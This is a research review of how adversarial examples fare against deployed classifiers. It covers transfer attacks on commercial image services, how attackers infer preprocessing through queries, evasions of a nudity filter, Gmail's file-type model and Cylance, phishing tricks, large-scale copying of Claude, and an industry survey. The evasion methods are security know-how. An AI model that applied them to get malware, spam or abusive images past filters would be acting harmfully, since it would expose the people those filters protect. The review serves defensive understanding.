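An attacker who makes an adversarial example on a surrogate leaves no record of queries to the target, but laboratory tests are weak evidence of whether the example will fool a commercial image service, which has its own training data, labels and preprocessing. Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers on three companies' platforms in 2016, but they had supplied the training data themselves.

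### Transfer to commercial image services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked company-trained models on four cloud platforms: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They trained their surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They used 180 combinations of surrogate architecture, depth, training and attack to alter the same 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial examples.

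Scoring the results was harder than in a laboratory, because the services return several labels, each with a confidence value, and the labels don't match ImageNet's. AWS labelled a picture of a baseball "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", in that order. Mao and colleagues listed by hand which labels were acceptable for each class and ignored any labels returned with low confidence. They counted a picture as misclassified if no remaining label fitted its original class. They counted it as matched if some label fitted the wrong class that the surrogate had chosen, even if the correct label was there too.

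The first two columns of figures are averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column gives results for random patterns that raise or lower every pixel value by a tenth of the brightness range. For each picture, the researchers tried up to 1,000 such patterns and stopped at the first that fooled the surrogate.

| Service | Misclassified, average | Matched, average | Misclassified, random patterns |
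|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

These rates are far below the 70% or more that the best transfer attacks reach in the laboratory. But the averages are for an attacker who picks a method blindly. They include attacks designed to make the smallest possible change, which barely cross even the surrogate's boundary. A single sign step did about 7 percentage points better than PGD.

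The random patterns did better than the average gradient attack on every service, although the surrogate served only to check whether a pattern worked. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the change. Across their attacks, the L2 norm of the change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with misclassification, while the correlation for the L-infinity norm was at most 0.41. A pattern that moves every value by the full L-infinity budget has the largest L2 norm that the budget allows. An attacker who accepts visible noise in the picture therefore doesn't need gradients.

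The services would have misclassified some of the pictures even without an attack. DeepFool on a pretrained surrogate makes only tiny changes, yet the paper's regression estimates its misclassification rate at about 17% for Google and 13% for Baidu, compared with less than 1% for AWS and Aliyun. These figures are rough, because the regression assumes that each attack adds the same amount on every service. Still, a good part of Google's 23% may come from ordinary errors or from labels missing from the researchers' list. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results. Amazon says that Rekognition keeps learning from new data, so rates from 2022 may not describe the current services.

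### Laboratory findings that failed on the services

Single-step attacks transferred better than their many-step versions, as they had in the laboratory when Wang and colleagues attacked ordinary networks. Other laboratory results did not carry over well.

Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates transfer better than complex ones. On the services Mao and colleagues tested, the depth of a ResNet surrogate made no difference for photographs of objects. Among VGG surrogates, the 16-layer network did about 8 points better than the versions with 11, 13 and 19 layers. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, since Mao and colleagues measured complexity by the number of layers and Demontis and colleagues by how much the loss varies. An attacker can easily count the layers of a public network, but the count was a poor guide to how well a surrogate transfers.

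Mao and colleagues found no dominant family, although earlier work had also singled out VGG as the one family whose examples transfer to every other. Pushing an example deeper into the surrogate's wrong class, measured by the gap between the two highest logits, did not reliably help either. On AWS and Aliyun, a larger gap made success no more likely. Logits have no fixed scale, so a large gap may only reflect a network whose logits are large. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities depends less on that scale and predicted success much better.

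Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet raised its accuracy by about 5 points and the matching rate by 2 points, but lowered the misclassification rate by 2 points. Both rates should have risen if pretraining simply made the surrogate more similar to the target. Mao and colleagues conclude that similarity between models is too vague an idea to guide an attack.

Targeted attacks, which almost never transfer according to an earlier study, had some success here. But the matching rates of 3% to 10% are a generous measure, because the attacker accepts whatever wrong class the surrogate produced, and the service may still list the correct one. An attacker who needed one particular wrong label, without the correct one beside it, would presumably do worse.

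### Not knowing how a service resizes a picture

An attacker who can query the service instead of using a surrogate still needs to know how images are preprocessed before they reach the model. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, put common preprocessing steps in front of a ResNet-18 and ran label-only attacks on the combination. The table gives the average L2 distance that HopSkipJump reached in untargeted attacks, with and without knowledge of the preprocessing step. Without any preprocessing, the distance was 3.6.

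| Preprocessing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels across | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping one pixel per block | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 16 levels of brightness | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

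Arithmetic accounts for the first two rows. When the service shrinks the picture by keeping one pixel per block, it discards about 95% of the pixels. An attacker who doesn't know this spreads the change evenly over all of them. Only 224/1,024 of the change's length falls on pixels that survive, so the change has to be about 4.6 times as long as one confined to those pixels. The table's figures, 16.5 and 3.6, differ by the same factor. Cropping discards far fewer pixels, and the same calculation gives a factor of 1.14, close to the measured 1.17.

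Extra queries did not make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In a targeted attack, the distances levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the unaware attacker never matched the informed one. Knowing the preprocessing also mattered more than the choice of attack. For preprocessing steps that shrink the input, the weakest attack that used this knowledge beat the strongest that didn't.

An attacker who knows that a system shrinks images before classifying them can shrink the image first, attack the small version, and then find the smallest change to the large image that shrinks to the same result. This doesn't work for rounding or JPEG compression, so there the attacker favours changes that survive the step. In both cases, the attacker who knew the preprocessing step ended up with an image closer to the original than when attacking the network without preprocessing.

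Several preprocessing steps in a row are harder to overcome. In targeted attacks with QEBA, the average distance was 19.1 on the bare model. With shrinking, cropping and 8-bit rounding combined, it was 122.4 for an attacker unaware of the preprocessing and 97.9 for one aware of it. Replacing the rounding with JPEG compression raised these distances to 283.1 and 153.7. According to the paper's summary, an aware attack is as effective as one on the bare model, but that describes single steps such as cropping and not combined steps, which most services probably use.

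The attacker can usually identify the preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two almost identical pictures that get different labels, so that nearly any change to the pictures would change one of the labels. They then guess a preprocessing step and alter the pictures in a way that step would remove, so the model would receive the same input as before if the guess were right. If the labels don't change over repeated trials, the guess is probably correct.

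Researchers queried ImageNet models that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, runs for the public, to identify how the models preprocess images. Finding a crop took 52 queries on average, and finding a JPEG setting took 70. Identifying a resizing step took 632 when the attacker considered every size from 200 to 800 pixels, but only 49 when they considered just the sizes that several public models use. General familiarity with image models thus cut the number of queries for this step by more than nine-tenths. The attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once per service. The method can find only steps on the attacker's list, and the operators of public models have little reason to choose unusual ones, so a company that wanted to hide its preprocessing could do so more thoroughly than these tests suggest.

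### Three tests with narrower aims

Debenedetti and colleagues found a commercial nudity detector much harder to evade than laboratory models, probably because ordinary image files store brightness in coarse steps. After their redesigned RayS attack had made 79 flagged queries, the median change over 200 pictures was still 32/255. Against laboratory models, they had reached 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries. The larger changes are noticeable, but a person can still see what the picture shows, which may be all the attacker needs. Earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five pictures because of the cost.

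In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) uploaded three datasets to Google's cloud prediction service, which trained a classifier on each without disclosing the method. The datasets covered spam, network intrusions, and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots. With 1,000 label queries, costing about 50 cents, the attacker got 97% to 100% of attack inputs accepted as legitimate. The attacker's copy of the spam classifier was only 48% accurate but still produced inputs that were accepted every time.

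But the attacker in this study could submit any combination of feature values. The accepted inputs did not have to resemble a particular spam message or work as spam, so they are not adversarial examples by the definition that most of the field uses. The experiment shows how little an attacker needs to know to find the region that a classifier accepts, which is the easy part of constructing an adversarial example.

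Public components can give an outsider white-box access to part of a closed system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Gmail, where a small model, which Google has published, identifies the type of each attachment and passes it to a suitable scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file made the model misidentify its type about 90% of the time, which sent the file to the wrong scanner. The attacker needed no knowledge of the scanners. Google has since deployed a hardened version of the model, and changing 50 bytes fooled it only about 20% of the time. The attack relied mostly on the gradient to choose the bytes, and testing more candidates at each step helped only up to a point.

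### Three products that gave too much away

In tests like these, researchers decide how much access the attacker gets. In the best-known public cases, outsiders found that a product revealed more than its maker had probably considered.

In 2019, the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers noticed that Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into the headers of the messages it processed. They collected scored messages, trained a copy of the model on them, and used the copy to learn what kind of email the filter scored favourably. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2019-20634, which covers the product up to September 2019. The filter had no query interface, but anyone who could send mail through it and read the headers had score-based access. Removing the scores from the headers ends that access, though a sender with an account behind the filter can still see which messages arrive, as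 Lowd and Meek's spammer could.

Cylance's malware detector ran on its customers' computers, so anyone with a copy could study it. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it had taken the product apart and found it unusually lenient towards files resembling a particular video game. Adding harmless material from the game to 384 malicious files got nearly 90% of them past the detector without affecting how they ran. Cylance responded by removing the most easily manipulated features and adding checks for files in which a few features dominate the score. Although the researchers had nearly white-box access, their attack needed no gradients. They used their access to find one weakness that let most of the files through.

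Apple's NeuralHash reduces a photograph to a short code, so it is not strictly a classifier. In August 2021 Apple announced that it would compare such codes with those of known images of child sexual abuse. Within two weeks, a developer extracted the model, which was already in Apple's operating system, and others soon produced unrelated pictures with the same code. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second, undisclosed check on its servers would catch false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Privacy campaigners had objected from the start, so the extraction may have had little to do with that decision.

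When a model is shipped to users' devices, it is hard to keep attackers from accessing it. *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study of mobile apps in which 41% of the apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

In all three cases, the people who found the weakness wanted to publish it. Criminals who find one have good reason to keep it secret, and a company that notices an attack may do the same. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because nobody reports an attack that goes unnoticed.

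### Copying at scale

Companies that run language models have better records of attempts to copy them, because copying takes many queries. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using its Claude models' answers to train their own. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A busy legitimate customer could easily exceed that. Only a very strict limit on each account would therefore have stopped the copying, and examining accounts separately would have revealed only a small part of it in each.

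The accusation comes from a competitor with a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check the logs. Most extraction research aims to copy a model's decision boundary, whereas a company that trains on another model's answers wants a model with similar abilities. An attacker might be able to use such a copy as a surrogate for making adversarial examples, but Anthropic's figures don't measure how well those examples would transfer.

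### What attackers do to real filters

To see what attackers try in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector that compares screenshots of web pages with the genuine sites of well-known companies. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 of them, from the 40 most imitated domains, as too uncertain to classify automatically. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples.

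None of the 100 pages looked like the product of a gradient attack. In 25 cases, the phishers had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 they had blurred the logo, and in 20 they had cropped it. On some pages they had left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used tricks like these against text recognition for decades. The tricks require no queries and no surrogate model, only the general knowledge that such a filter looks for logos and names.

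This sample can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a picture how its maker produced it. More seriously, they looked only at pages the detector was unsure about. A fully successful adversarial example would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not have been in the sample. The logs show that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but they can't rule out more sophisticated ones.

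There are still good reasons to expect attackers to use simple tricks. The same paper describes Facebook's four layers of defence against spam. The first looks for automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual patterns of activity. Only the fourth examines the content with the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer removed it, and the same post may get a different response another time. A label-only attacker therefore can't tell whether the classifier rejected the post or the account looked suspicious.

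Network intrusion detectors reveal even less. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot query them, and that their features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely. It argues that changes made without any knowledge of the model are the most practical threat. It also repeats Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that nobody has documented a real intrusion that used gradients. This argument is about which attackers are likely, and the absence of documented cases is open to the same doubts as the incident database.

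People with query access and an incentive can evade a classifier with very few queries. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that each got past seven detectors without looking any different. The detectors returned a probability for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded with all 70 combinations of page and detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners averaged fewer than five queries per combination and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work rather than on a general attack algorithm.

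The winners also took the full 42 days, with two people working on it. The third-placed entrant worked alone and had finished by day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had apparently automated most of the work. The winners spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how many queries their rivals used, so their time is not an exact measure of effort. Still, the contest illustrates a weakness in nearly all comparisons of attacks by query count, which is that expertise can replace queries but the effort it requires is not counted.

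### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

Only operators can say whether their deployed systems allow any of this. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who work with AI in industry. About half had models in production. The researchers asked whether a third party could reach the training data, submit inputs, see outputs or access the model itself.

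| What outsiders can reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Submit inputs and see outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| Inputs, outputs and training data, but not the model | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

Grosse and colleagues counted white-box evasion as possible for 4.1% of respondents' systems and black-box evasion for 34.6%. Researchers test most defences against an attacker with full knowledge, who is therefore rare in practice. The 7.4% of respondents whose systems accept inputs but return nothing are in some ways more neglected, and an attacker on such a system has to rely entirely on transfer.

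Respondents also said how many queries an outsider could make. Some 36.5% said none, about 15.5% said fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% gave a figure between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by 8 of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared. They conclude that researchers assume attackers can make an unrealistic number of queries.

That conclusion soon became outdated. Square Attack, which already existed at the time of the survey, and the newer DPAttack often fool an undefended image classifier within 100 queries when fairly large changes to the image are allowed. A limit of 100 queries still protects against attackers who need small changes or a particular wrong label.

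The survey also found that industrial datasets often have fewer features than researchers' datasets. This helps an attacker who has to query the classifier, because there are fewer directions to explore. But the features of a loan application or a network connection are much harder to alter freely than pixels.

The survey's percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests. When asked about access, 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model, yet only 36.5% put the number of possible queries at zero. Grosse and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners, and about three-quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about. Someone who didn't know that their product wrote its scores into email headers might well have answered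 that outsiders could not see the outputs.

In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of respondents took a model from a third party and trained it further on their own data. Grosse and colleagues asked about this with tampered models in mind, but the answer is also relevant to surrogates. If the third-party model is public, an attacker who guesses which one it was can download it and use it as a surrogate, since the target started from the same weights. The survey did not record how many of the models were public or how much the further training had changed them.
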